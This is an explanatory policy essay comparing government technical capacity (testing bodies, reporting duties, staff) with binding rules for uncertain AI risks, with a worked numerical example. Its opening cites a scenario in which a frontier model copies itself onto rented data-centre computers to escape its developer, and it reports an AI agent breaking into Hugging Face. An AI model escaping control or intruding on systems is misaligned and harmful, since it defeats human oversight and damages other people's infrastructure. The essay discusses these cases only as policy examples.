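# Government technical capacity for responding to uncertain AI risks, compared with rule-making

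## What technical capacity is and how it differs from rule-making

Governments have two broad ways to prepare for dangers from advanced AI. Rule-making means setting binding requirements for the companies that build it. Technical capacity is governments' own ability to understand the technology and act on what they learn, and it includes people who know how AI models work, equipment to test them, channels for warnings and a practised plan for emergencies. Most governments that take the subject seriously do some of each. The right balance is contested, largely because nobody knows which dangers will appear, or when.

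*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) considers a scenario in which a company's frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, copies itself onto rented computers in a commercial data centre before release. The paper asks who would detect the escape, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers it would need to stop the model. Less dramatic cases also raise the questions of who in government can find out whether a new model is dangerous and who can act if it is.

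Three bodies come up whenever people try to answer. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside a ministry that tests frontier models and has no regulatory powers. The United States has CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which began as the US AI Safety Institute and has officially been CAISSI since autumn 2026. The European Union has the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, the bloc's main AI law. (The extra S in CAISSI stands for "super", and presumably follows from a presidential order of 29 September, covered in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.)

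The UK has good testers, but nobody there has the power to hold back a suspect AI model. UK regulators can neither test an AI system before release nor prevent its release, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, a summary of a parliamentary report. In the US, one office assesses models and another can restrict them. CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting the AI developer Anthropic in June 2026, as Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* mentions. The EU gives both roles to one office, at least on paper.

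In July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. The break-in happened only days before the AI Office gained its power to investigate and fine (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The EU already had binding rules and a technical staff, but Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that it had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai).

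### The parts of capacity

Technical capacity is a government's stock of skilled staff, tools, information, money and practised procedures for understanding and acting on AI risks. A government capability is one specific thing a government can do, such as test a model or order a data centre to cut off a customer. Mengesha and colleagues write each capability as a function paired with a target, such as "contain" with "compute", and use "capacity" for how much of that capability a government has. What an AI model can do, such as find flaws in software, is usually called model capability.

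Technical capacity has six parts: staff, information, testing, monitoring, response procedures and the money to pay for them. Staff come first because the rest is of little use without people who can design a test and notice when its result is wrong. Information means what developers know about their own models, including internal test results, the state of their safeguards and how well they guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Testing requires software, computing power and access to the model. Monitoring tracks new releases and failures in real-world use between tests. Response procedures settle in advance who receives reports of a problem and who decides what to do.

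Having plenty of one part of technical capacity does not make up for lacking another. The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of computing. Yet in September 2026 it said in a published letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes this, along with reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending a US review. The minister then announced that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Still, a laboratory that needs someone else's permission to test models can suddenly lose access to them, and hiring more researchers would not prevent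 this.

CAISI's trouble in the same months was procedural. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information.

### Skill without power, and power without skill

Legal authority is the power to compel access, information or action in a particular case. Rule-making sets requirements that every company in scope must meet, with penalties for breach. One statute often supplies both, but either can exist without the other. An official may have the power to demand a company's documents even if no law says how safe a model has to be. Rules can also apply before a regulator has the power to enforce them. The EU's obligations for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission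 could not investigate breaches or fine anyone until 2 August 2026.

Skill and power can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations.

| | Not empowered | Empowered |
|---|---|---|
| **Skilled** | AISI: tests frontier models before release, but only with the developers' consent | EU AI Office since August 2026: can demand documents, evaluate models and fine providers, with a small staff |
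| **Not skilled** | Some EU member states in early 2026, for the AI systems that national authorities supervise | US Federal Aviation Administration, when it assessed the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software |

Giving an agency more power may not solve a problem if its staff lack the technical understanding to use that power well. The Federal Aviation Administration can refuse to certify an aircraft, but *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the agency's engineers did not fully grasp the risks of MCAS, the software later implicated in the 737 MAX crashes. The software ended up in a low-risk category and so escaped closer scrutiny. Limited resources and industry pressure also played a part, but the case still largely reflects a lack of technical understanding.

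AISI has technical skill but lacks regulatory power. A House of Commons committee wants to leave AISI as it is and create a separate regulator that could pause high-risk training, prohibit deployment and suspend services, according to the summary in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and AISI would supply the evidence. This deliberately separates skill from power, and it will work only if the regulator has enough skill of its own to understand what AISI tells it.

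The AI Office only narrowly qualifies for its cell in the table. Soares reports that it has 145 staff, of whom 38 work in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its new powers early, told Soares that such a small team should focus on the few providers with the most capable models.

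The evidence is thinnest for the remaining cell. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight of the EU's 27 member states had notified the Commission of a single contact point for supervising AI systems, which they were due to do the previous August. A missing notice suggests that no one is clearly in charge of supervision, but it does not prove that a country lacks experts or has passed no law.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

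An insurer pricing fire insurance for houses faces risk, because it knows what can happen and has long records showing how often. Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the possible outcomes or their probabilities.

Severe AI dangers belong to the second kind. Mengesha and colleagues point out that expert timelines for advanced AI differ by orders of magnitude and that new model capabilities can emerge abruptly. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay that favours building capacity ahead of heavy regulation, Winter and Bullock (2026) add that even a model's developers may not know at first what it can do. There is also no series of past model escapes from which to estimate a rate.

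This is a problem for ordinary government planning, which ranks threats by likelihood and impact and prepares for the highest-ranked ones. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and any risk with an assessed likelihood below one in 100,000 years. Mengesha and colleagues note that some forecasts now put severe AI risks well above that threshold. But a planner who wants to include such a risk still has to assign it a likelihood, and that figure will depend mostly on which expert the planner consulted.

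Not every AI harm is like this. Fraudsters already use AI to write convincing messages, police forces can count the cases, and a government can treat them like other fraud. Planning under deep uncertainty also still requires some prediction. Winter and Bullock concede that their proposal rests on forecasts that AI may bring a transformation as large as the industrial revolution and that such AI would have both military and civilian uses. The proposal is attractive because these forecasts are much weaker than one that specifies a date and a mechanism.

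Mengesha and colleagues argue that it is easier to define what a government must be able to do than to compare the likelihood of disasters. That seems right for general functions, such as knowing whom to call at a cloud company, which helps in many different emergencies. It is less clearly right for specialised functions, because a government that tests whether a model can help design a pathogen has already guessed where the danger lies.

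### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Technology changes faster than legislatures and courts can adapt, so rules come too late or address circumstances that no longer exist. Lawyers who study new technology call this the pacing problem. Trying to legislate ahead of changes is also risky. Winter and Bullock give the example of the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which tried to anticipate the consequences of home taping, but the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

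Agencies with skilled analysts can fall behind, just as legislators can. Winter and Bullock recall that the International Energy Agency underestimated the growth of solar power for more than a decade, repeatedly forecasting that it would level off or fall while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year. Skilled staff make it possible to see a change coming, but they can still miss it.

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to control because little depends on it, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much of the economy depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of an Edwardian royal commission on the motor car, whose main concern was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

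A faster legislature would solve the pacing problem but not Collingridge's dilemma, because in a technology's early years it still would not know what to forbid and might well pass a law that addressed the wrong risk.

Technical capacity helps with one side of the dilemma, because testing and monitoring let a government learn something useful sooner. It does much less about the other side, the difficulty of controlling a technology once it has spread. The Commons committee heard that some models cannot reliably be recalled once people have widely copied and distributed them, so a government could fully understand such a model and still have no reliable way to withdraw it. To act while control is still easy, officials need legal authority before the knowledge arrives, and a legislature has to grant that authority while the case for it still looks speculative. Collingridge put little faith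 in better forecasting. He advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct, and this advice applies to statutes as well as machines.

### Where rules and capacity overlap

So far rules and capacity have looked like alternatives. In practice each tends to need the other.

Reuel and colleagues divide a regulator's work into setting priorities, turning them into requirements that someone can check, and enforcing those requirements, and they argue that all three take technical expertise. The AI Act shows why enforcement does. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the provider must then notify the Commission. When Reuel and colleagues wrote in 2024, no method existed to verify whether a company was training a large model, so the rule depended on companies reporting themselves. Better-informed regulators catch more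 breaches, and companies that expect to be caught have more reason to comply.

Rules can also build technical capacity. One example is a reporting duty, a legal requirement to give information to a government body rather than publish it. This is one of the cheaper ways to build capacity, because the agency learns what developers know and gets practice in handling secrets. Under President Biden, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their internal safety results and the measures protecting their model weights. Winter and Bullock estimate that this would have meant about five companies each sending one email every few months. The proposal went no further after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Laws such as California's SB 53 mostly require companies to publish documents instead.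 Outside researchers can read these, but they contain less detail because companies don't want to reveal trade secrets publicly.

Winter and Bullock expect agencies that start collecting information early to be better at it when it matters. This is plausible, but they offer it as common sense rather than a measured result, and it assumes that someone at the agency can interpret the information.

The EU AI Office shows how technical capacity and rule-making overlap. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) set it up before the AI Act had formally passed, so that preparation could start early. The coming Act gave the Commission a reason to build a technical team, which then had the Act to enforce. Under the decision, the Office's tasks include building tools and benchmarks for evaluating models, watching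 for unforeseen risks, and investigating possible breaches.

On 29 August 2026, less than a month after its new powers began, the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information. One set covered safety, security and independent evaluation. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Companies that send incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risk a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the Office may evaluate a model itself, which will require staff with the skills to do it.

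## Whether to build capacity first or write binding rules now

The EU built its technical office and its binding law at the same time. Most governments have less money and political attention, so they have to decide which comes first. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, April 2026) makes the fullest case for starting with capacity.

Their argument has four premises:

1. There is a real possibility that within ten years AI will bring a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. They call such AI transformative.
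2. Nobody knows what transformative AI will be able to do, what good and harm will come of it, or how best to govern it.
3. A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will sooner or later need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so a government that waits until transformative AI exists will have waited too long.

They conclude from these that governments should now build the institutions, information channels and legal powers they would need to regulate well, and put off most limits on what companies may develop until those limits prove necessary. They propose reporting duties, audits, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better defences against the theft of model weights, and faster hiring. Several of these measures are binding rules. Winter and Bullock accept laws that require companies to give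 the government information, but object to laws that restrict development before anyone knows which restrictions make sense. The dispute is therefore narrower than a choice between capacity and rules.

The word "radical" refers to spending. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost without limit on capacity, because even a 5% chance of improving such a large transition would justify spending that will probably achieve nothing. This is the least convincing part of the essay. The same arithmetic would justify nearly any project with a small chance of helping, including a strict licensing law, unless lost innovation is the only downside that counts. Winter and Bullock do treat every other downside as negligible.

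These arguments rest on option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more. A company that runs a cheap pilot before buying an expensive system pays a little to keep the larger decision open. But delay doesn't always preserve an option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, takes three conditions from earlier work on investment: a credible right to act later, a limited loss if things go badly, and a real decision still to make. A government laboratory that finds a dangerous model but has no authority to act fails the first condition, because it learns of a loss early without being able to prevent it.

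Acting early is sometimes better than waiting. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) considers a planner who can cut carbon emissions now or wait to learn how sensitive the climate is. Waiting can be the better choice if the planner learns fast and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better if learning is slow and a tipping point may be close. Winter and Bullock's premises imply that AI may change fast, but they don't establish how fast governments can learn about it.

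### Testing the premises

Winter and Bullock assume that transformative AI is possible within ten years and do not defend this premise, saying others have debated it enough. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and they regard any probability put on AI catastrophe as guesswork. A reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, objects that a gradual start would not show that AI is continuous with past technologies. The objection is fair, but it matters less than one might expect, because Narayanan and Kapoor also want more technical expertise in government, early-warning systems and whistleblower protection. A moderate investment in capacity therefore makes sense even to people who reject Winter and Bullock's premise, though almost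 unlimited spending does not.

The premise that AI risks are uncertain is better supported. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has drawn up scenarios for AI in 2030 that range from a plateau to faster progress. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) notes that the OECD found too little evidence to rule out any of them. The people who build a technology can also badly misjudge it. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, whose designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand others to serious radiation.

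A law professor's review in Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. Uncertainty about what AI will do years from now is a poor reason to delay rules against harmful uses that already exist, such as fraud.

Winter and Bullock use nuclear weapons to argue that government oversight is inevitable. They argue that someone may think governments overregulated nuclear power and still not want private individuals to buy bombs. This shows that some oversight will be necessary, but not where to apply it. Kapoor and Narayanan also compare AI with nuclear weapons in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that rival states can match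 the leading models within months. If they are right, much of the useful work lies outside the AI companies, in places like hospitals, power grids and the firms that make synthetic DNA.

The argument depends most on the premise about lead times, which has the least evidence behind it. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), which surveyed experts on European AI policy over several rounds, most respondents expected AI to outpace governments' ability to regulate it within the next decade. This is informed opinion about whether regulation will keep up, and it doesn't establish how long it takes to build a competent technical body. The premise is also in tension with the first one, because if transformative AI could arrive within ten years, perhaps much sooner, and capacity takes years to build, then capacity may also come too late. Winter and Bullock infer that governments should start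 building it at once, but someone else could accept both premises and infer that the public needs protection in the meantime.

An earlier online preview by Winter and Bullock listed a further assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The final list leaves it out, but the essay still depends on it. Winter and Bullock say that science cannot settle the balance of benefit and risk, so they use the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. Much of the disagreement comes from this presumption, because someone who starts from the opposite one can accept all four premises and still want strict limits today.

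### Anticipation and resilience

The argument predates the debate about AI risk. Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, distinguished anticipation, which tries to prevent harm, from resilience, which means learning from harm and recovering from it. According to the publisher's summary of his book *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky thought that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm but that resilience usually works better.

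His reason, as Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety*, was that anticipation requires a government to know what the harm will be, how likely it is, and what remedy will work without making things worse. Resilience needs general resources such as knowledge, wealth and organisation, which people can use against problems they did not foresee. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Short's (1990) review of the book, reports that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where people can both predict a change and know what to do about it. Where only one of these holds, he still chose resilience, since prevention may do more harm than good and forgo benefits nobody has discovered yet.

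Technical capacity looks much like one of Wildavsky's general resources, and deep uncertainty clearly does not meet his conditions for anticipation. But his views fit awkwardly with the case for a government laboratory, because he trusted decentralised trial and error, above all in markets, and was suspicious of central bodies that check each trial in advance. Short thought Wildavsky had overlooked how much public monitoring of health had contributed to the safety he celebrated. He also criticised Wildavsky for adding up benefits and harms across society with little regard for who suffers from other people's errors.

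Trial and error also assumes that people survive the errors. Wildavsky recognized this ten years before the book, in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978), which said that if the slightest error could spread through a system and cause a catastrophe, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". The two camps disagree about whether severe AI failures are of this kind.

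Narayanan and Kapoor apply the idea of resilience to AI, meaning action taken before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They sort the measures into four groups and call three of them "no regret" policies, because they help whatever AI turns out to be: strengthening institutions such as the free press, building technical and institutional expertise, and direct protections such as early-warning systems and incident reporting. The fourth group includes releasing models openly and having several regulators instead of one. These measures would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue this group cautiously and stay ready to change course, though that is hard with open release because nobody can recall the copies.

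Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is cybersecurity. They observe that the defence against computer worms, which once caused billions of dollars in damage, came from better software, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws, rather than from restricting access to computers. They admit that the transition was painful, and that 15-year-olds took down leading shopping sites and search engines.

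They also explain why governments have neglected resilience. It takes legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and the US federal government is bad at all of these, whereas restricting a handful of AI companies may take only a president's order. This is a problem for anyone who favours building capacity first, because the better policy may also be the one that governments are least likely to carry out.

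### Permissionless innovation and precaution

Advocates of permissionless innovation want governments to do much less. They would let companies build and release new technology without asking first, while the government enforces existing law and helps industry agree on voluntary standards. The best-known advocate is Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. His statement to a congressional subcommittee, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), warns against European-style regulation and quotes the complaint that paperwork "favors the powerful", since only large firms can afford to comply. An earlier R Street Institute study (2023) credits professional and non-governmental bodies with developing important norms for the use of algorithms.

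The standard reply is that the market undervalues safety. Kolt (2024), a legal scholar, says this is because AI laboratories are under pressure to outpace their competitors and are unlikely to bear the full social cost of the harm their systems cause. Winter and Bullock add that companies can agree on excellent safety standards but have no legal means to make a defector follow them.

Thierer supports some government capacity. According to R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*, he recommended that Congress override state rules on frontier models and set up a standing working group, led by NIST and CAISI, to resolve remaining conflicts between federal and state policy. Winter and Bullock disagree with him about the states. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. They point out that such a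 ban would have been hard to reverse because Congress passes so few laws (27 in all of 2023). Forbidding rules can therefore limit later choices, just as a bad rule can.

People at the other end want proof of safety first. In its strictest form, the precautionary principle forbids an activity that might endanger the public until whoever wants to do it proves it is safe. The EU uses a milder version that weighs the drawbacks of regulating against those of not regulating. Under a third version, which applies only to catastrophes, even a small chance of an unlimited loss outweighs a large chance of a limited gain.

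In practice, precaution usually means licensing. An article in Lawfare compares this to the approval a new aircraft needs before it flies. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* proposes requiring licences for training runs above a set amount of computing, and letting regulators test models before release and hold back any that exceed limits defined in advance.

Winter and Bullock answer the argument from catastrophe by saying that authoritarian states would keep developing AI whatever democracies did, and that powerful AI might itself prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the stakes may be unlimited on both sides. These are decent arguments against halting all development, but they are much weaker against a power to hold back one dangerous release, because research could continue.

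Winter and Bullock also warn that early rules become outdated. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. This is good evidence, but mostly against writing a fixed number into a statute. Winter and Bullock propose letting an agency define which models the law covers and update the definition, and a licensing law could do the same.

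### Why some would write the rules first

The most serious objection to building capacity first is that irreversible harm may come before the capacity is ready. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company chose to give it only to selected organisations that run critical infrastructure, but no government could have stopped it from choosing otherwise, as Just Security's article stresses. Winter and Bullock concede that releasing such a model without warning would probably have been legal. Another company might publish the weights of a similar model.

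Defenders of capacity can rightly point out that legislators in 2023 would have struggled to describe Mythos in a statute, and that a regulator with a general power to pause releases would need skilled testers to know when to use it. These points support having both the testers and the power. With testers alone, officials would have been well informed about whether to release Mythos, but the decision would still have been entirely Anthropic's.

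Another objection is that the state will never catch up. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the Montreal institute Mila, told Canada's parliament that matching the AI companies' technical competence would be very difficult. Investors who expect enormous profits from superintelligence let the companies pay far higher salaries. Krueger would therefore start by holding the companies more accountable and regulating them more seriously.

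Winter and Bullock accept the diagnosis and say that private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude. But they argue that a government doesn't need as many experts as Google, only enough to ask good questions and notice bad answers. In a follow-up article, Bullock (2026) cites Britain's AISI, which has ten times the funding of its US counterpart, as evidence that a government can attract these experts.

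Rules also work badly when the agencies applying them lack technical skill. Pahlka (2024) describes a federal security law that offers some 300 safeguards for teams building the US government's own software to choose from. In practice, teams often have to apply all 300, because the managers who sign off lack the expertise to judge which ones matter and nobody wants to be blamed for leaving one out. This leaves less time for the testing that would make the software secure. A regulator of AI companies without technical staff could easily end up with a similar checklist.

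Krueger also asked for independent experts to have access to details of how companies train, deploy and monitor their systems. This would be a binding rule that mainly produces knowledge, and Winter and Bullock want something very similar.

Access is also the weak point of any arrangement that depends on goodwill, as Britain found with Mythos 5.1. The obvious remedy is a legal right of access. Winter and Bullock favour reporting duties and a statute making CAISI permanent, so their plan does not require access to be voluntary. But a government that hires the staff and leaves the legislation for later will have only voluntary access until it legislates.

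The last objection is that people could call for building capacity first in order to delay regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares recent calls for more evidence on AI with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, which for years responded to proposed regulation by asking for more research. The paper sets a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing an AI bill beside a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change. With the subjects blanked out, the three are hard to tell apart.

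The resemblance doesn't prove bad faith, since people who are honestly unsure would use much the same words. Casper and colleagues argue, more usefully, that a shortage of evidence can itself be a reason to regulate. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Process rules for AI would produce the evidence that everyone says is missing. Casper and colleagues largely agree with Winter and Bullock on this, although they start from the case for regulation and Winter and Bullock start from the case for restraint.

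A stated point at which the waiting ends could still distinguish preparation from delay. A reader commenting on Bullock's article called deciding when to exercise the option the harder problem. One answer is an if-then rule, a requirement that takes effect only when a stated trigger occurs, such as a model passing a particular test for dangerous abilities. Winter, Bullock and Xavier all recommend such rules. Britain's government, by contrast, has never named the evidence that would make it act. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) called AISI an excellent foundation and argued that frontier models already warranted rules of their own, but more than a year later Britain still has none. Without a stated trigger, an outsider can't tell whether this is patience or drift.

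### The hammer objection

People who distrust regulators worry about the opposite failure. Bullock imagines a libertarian objecting that agencies given new tools may start to see problems that don't exist. On this view, an agency full of AI experts will look for work, and its budget will depend on finding some. *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments tend to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense, so reasonable safety rules will come bundled with costly ones.

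This worry has some historical support. Kapoor and Narayanan write that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteed government access to private communications, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released an encryption tool. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping. But courts and presidents eventually rolled those restrictions back, which shows that a bad rule on digital technology need not be permanent.

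Winter and Bullock answer that most of what they propose gives officials knowledge rather than coercive power. An agency that is good at testing models can't do much harm with that skill alone, and they deliberately left wider emergency powers off their list. For the rest of their proposals, they rely on oversight by elected politicians, which is a weaker safeguard if those politicians are the ones misusing the agency. Another reader of Bullock's article pointed out that the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, a leading US technology regulator, at will. Bullock admits that he cannot promise there will be no abuse.

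The reply also weakens the argument it defends, because option value depends on a credible right to act. If capacity is harmless because it comes without power, it is also worth less in an emergency. A government can ease the dilemma by granting a narrow power with a clear trigger and a time limit, but any body able to stop a dangerous model could also stop a safe one by mistake.

### A worked example with invented numbers

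A small calculation can show what someone has to believe to prefer one policy to another. **Every number in it is invented**, and Narayanan and Kapoor would object to assigning a probability at all.

Suppose a danger from AI is real with probability 0.2, and causes a loss of 100 if it is real and nobody prevents it. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20. A rule passed now causes a loss of 8 and halves the harm from the danger, so its expected loss is 8 + 0.2 × 50 = 18, which is slightly better than doing nothing.

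Suppose the government builds capacity instead, at a cost of 2. Its experts detect a real danger with probability 0.8 and raise a false alarm with probability 0.1 when there is no danger. Responding costs 10. The response comes in time with probability *t*, which reduces the harm to 10. If the experts miss the danger or the response is late, the loss is the full 100.

- Capacity costs 2 whatever happens.
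- False alarms add 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.8.
- The danger itself would cost 20 on average if nobody ever responded in time.
- A timely response replaces a loss of 100 with a loss of 20, which saves 80. It happens with probability 0.2 × 0.8 × *t*, so on average it saves 12.8*t*.

The expected loss is therefore 22.8 − 12.8*t*. This is lower than the early rule's expected loss only if *t* is greater than 0.375, and lower than the expected loss from doing nothing only if *t* is greater than about 0.22. If officials detect the danger but can never act in time, perhaps because they must first ask a legislature for the power, the loss is 22.8, and doing nothing would have been better than paying for capacity.

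A reporting duty changes the result slightly. If it adds 0.5 to the loss and raises the chance of detecting a real danger to 0.95, the expected loss becomes 23.3 − 15.2*t*, which is lower than the early rule's once *t* exceeds about 0.35. The table also includes a policy of doing both, assuming that the rule halves any remaining harm.

| Expected loss | *t* = 0.2 | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
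| Do nothing | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Rule now | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Capacity | 20.2 | 16.4 | 11.3 |
| Capacity and a reporting duty | 20.3 | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| Rule now and capacity | 19.7 | 18.0 | 15.8 |

Better detection helps little if a government acts slowly. At *t* = 0.2 the reporting duty's benefit falls just short of its small cost, while at *t* = 0.9 the benefit is several times the cost. The jump in detection to 0.95 is also optimistic. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the institute where Bullock works, warns that the EU's duty has important limits and could miss incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. If the duty raised detection only to 0.85, its benefit would exceed its cost only when *t* was above about 0.63.

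The same calculation can include the hammer objection. An overeager agency that raised false alarms half the time, instead of one time in ten, would add 3.2 to the expected loss. Building capacity would then beat the early rule only if *t* were above about 0.63.

Changing the probability of the danger matters more. If it is 0.5 and everything else stays the same, doing nothing now costs 50 and the early rule costs 33. Capacity alone costs 52.5 − 32*t*, so it beats the rule only if *t* is above 0.61. Doing both costs 35.5 − 14*t*, which is better than either alone for any *t* between about 0.18 and 0.94. At a probability of 0.2, doing both was never the best choice because the rule was an expensive precaution against something that probably wouldn't happen. At 0.5, the rule is worth its cost because it limits the damage whenever the experts miss the danger or the response comes late.

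## How fast rules and technical teams can act and adapt

In that calculation, whether capacity was worth its cost depended on *t*, the chance that officials respond in time. Technical teams mostly do move faster than legislatures or regulators, as people who favour capacity usually assume, but the usual comparison exaggerates the difference. It compares the weeks needed to test one model with the years needed to write a rule that covers every later model. It is fairer to compare the time needed to set up a testing body with the time needed to make a rule, and the time needed to test the next model with the time needed to amend the rule.

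### How long rules take

US agencies usually make a rule by publishing a draft, inviting public comments and then publishing a final version. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced 16 rules through this process and found that they took just over four years on average. The average was about one year at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, three at the Department of Transportation and seven at the Food and Drug Administration. The quickest rule, on online forums for shareholders, took eight months, and the slowest, on the labels that tell doctors how to use a drug, took nearly 14 years.

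GAO warned that these 16 rules were not representative of all rule-making. Some officials said that rules on complex or new subjects usually take longer, although the Department of Transportation finished its requirements for human space flight in just under two years.

Workplace safety rules are slower still. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) examined 58 standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. They took seven years and nine months on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. The nine with a timetable set by Congress or a court averaged four years and seven months. But agencies often miss such deadlines. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001) found that the Federal Aviation Administration met the requirements Congress set for its rule-making in at most half of cases.

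Other counts are lower. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports a study by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that a rule with large economic effects takes about two and a half years from its first appearance on an agency's agenda. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a median of 13 months in *What Regulatory Ossification*. That figure includes some rules that agencies issued instantly, and a median is less affected than an average by rules that take a decade. Cato attributes OSHA's slowness to industry resistance, which its rules almost always provoke. A binding rule on frontier models would probably provoke similar resistance, so four years is a more realistic guess than 13 months.

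For most of the 16 rules in the 2009 report, the agency spent at least as long preparing the draft as on all the later steps. Part of this preparation is technical work. Mine safety officials told GAO in 2012 that they could draw on inspectors who visit every mine at least twice a year and on a research group devoted to mining. OSHA, by contrast, has to learn about hazards from time-consuming site visits. So some of the delay that people blame on rule-making is time the agency spends learning its subject, and a government that already had technical staff could shorten that time.

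Laws can also take effect quickly once signed, though preparing them can take much longer. California's transparency law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after the governor signed it on 29 September 2025. Counting from February 2024, when the state began arguing about the bill's vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, the process took almost two years. An agency that already has the necessary power can act faster by issuing an order than by writing a rule, as the Commerce Department did when it restricted exports in June 2026.

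### The EU AI Act's timetable

The AI Act has taken much longer, and part of it is still years away.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models begin |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems begin (originally August 2026) |
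| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside products begin (originally August 2027) |

The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models five years and three months after it proposed the Act. But lawmakers added those duties during the negotiations, so the slow process at least let them respond to a technology that changed while they were debating it.

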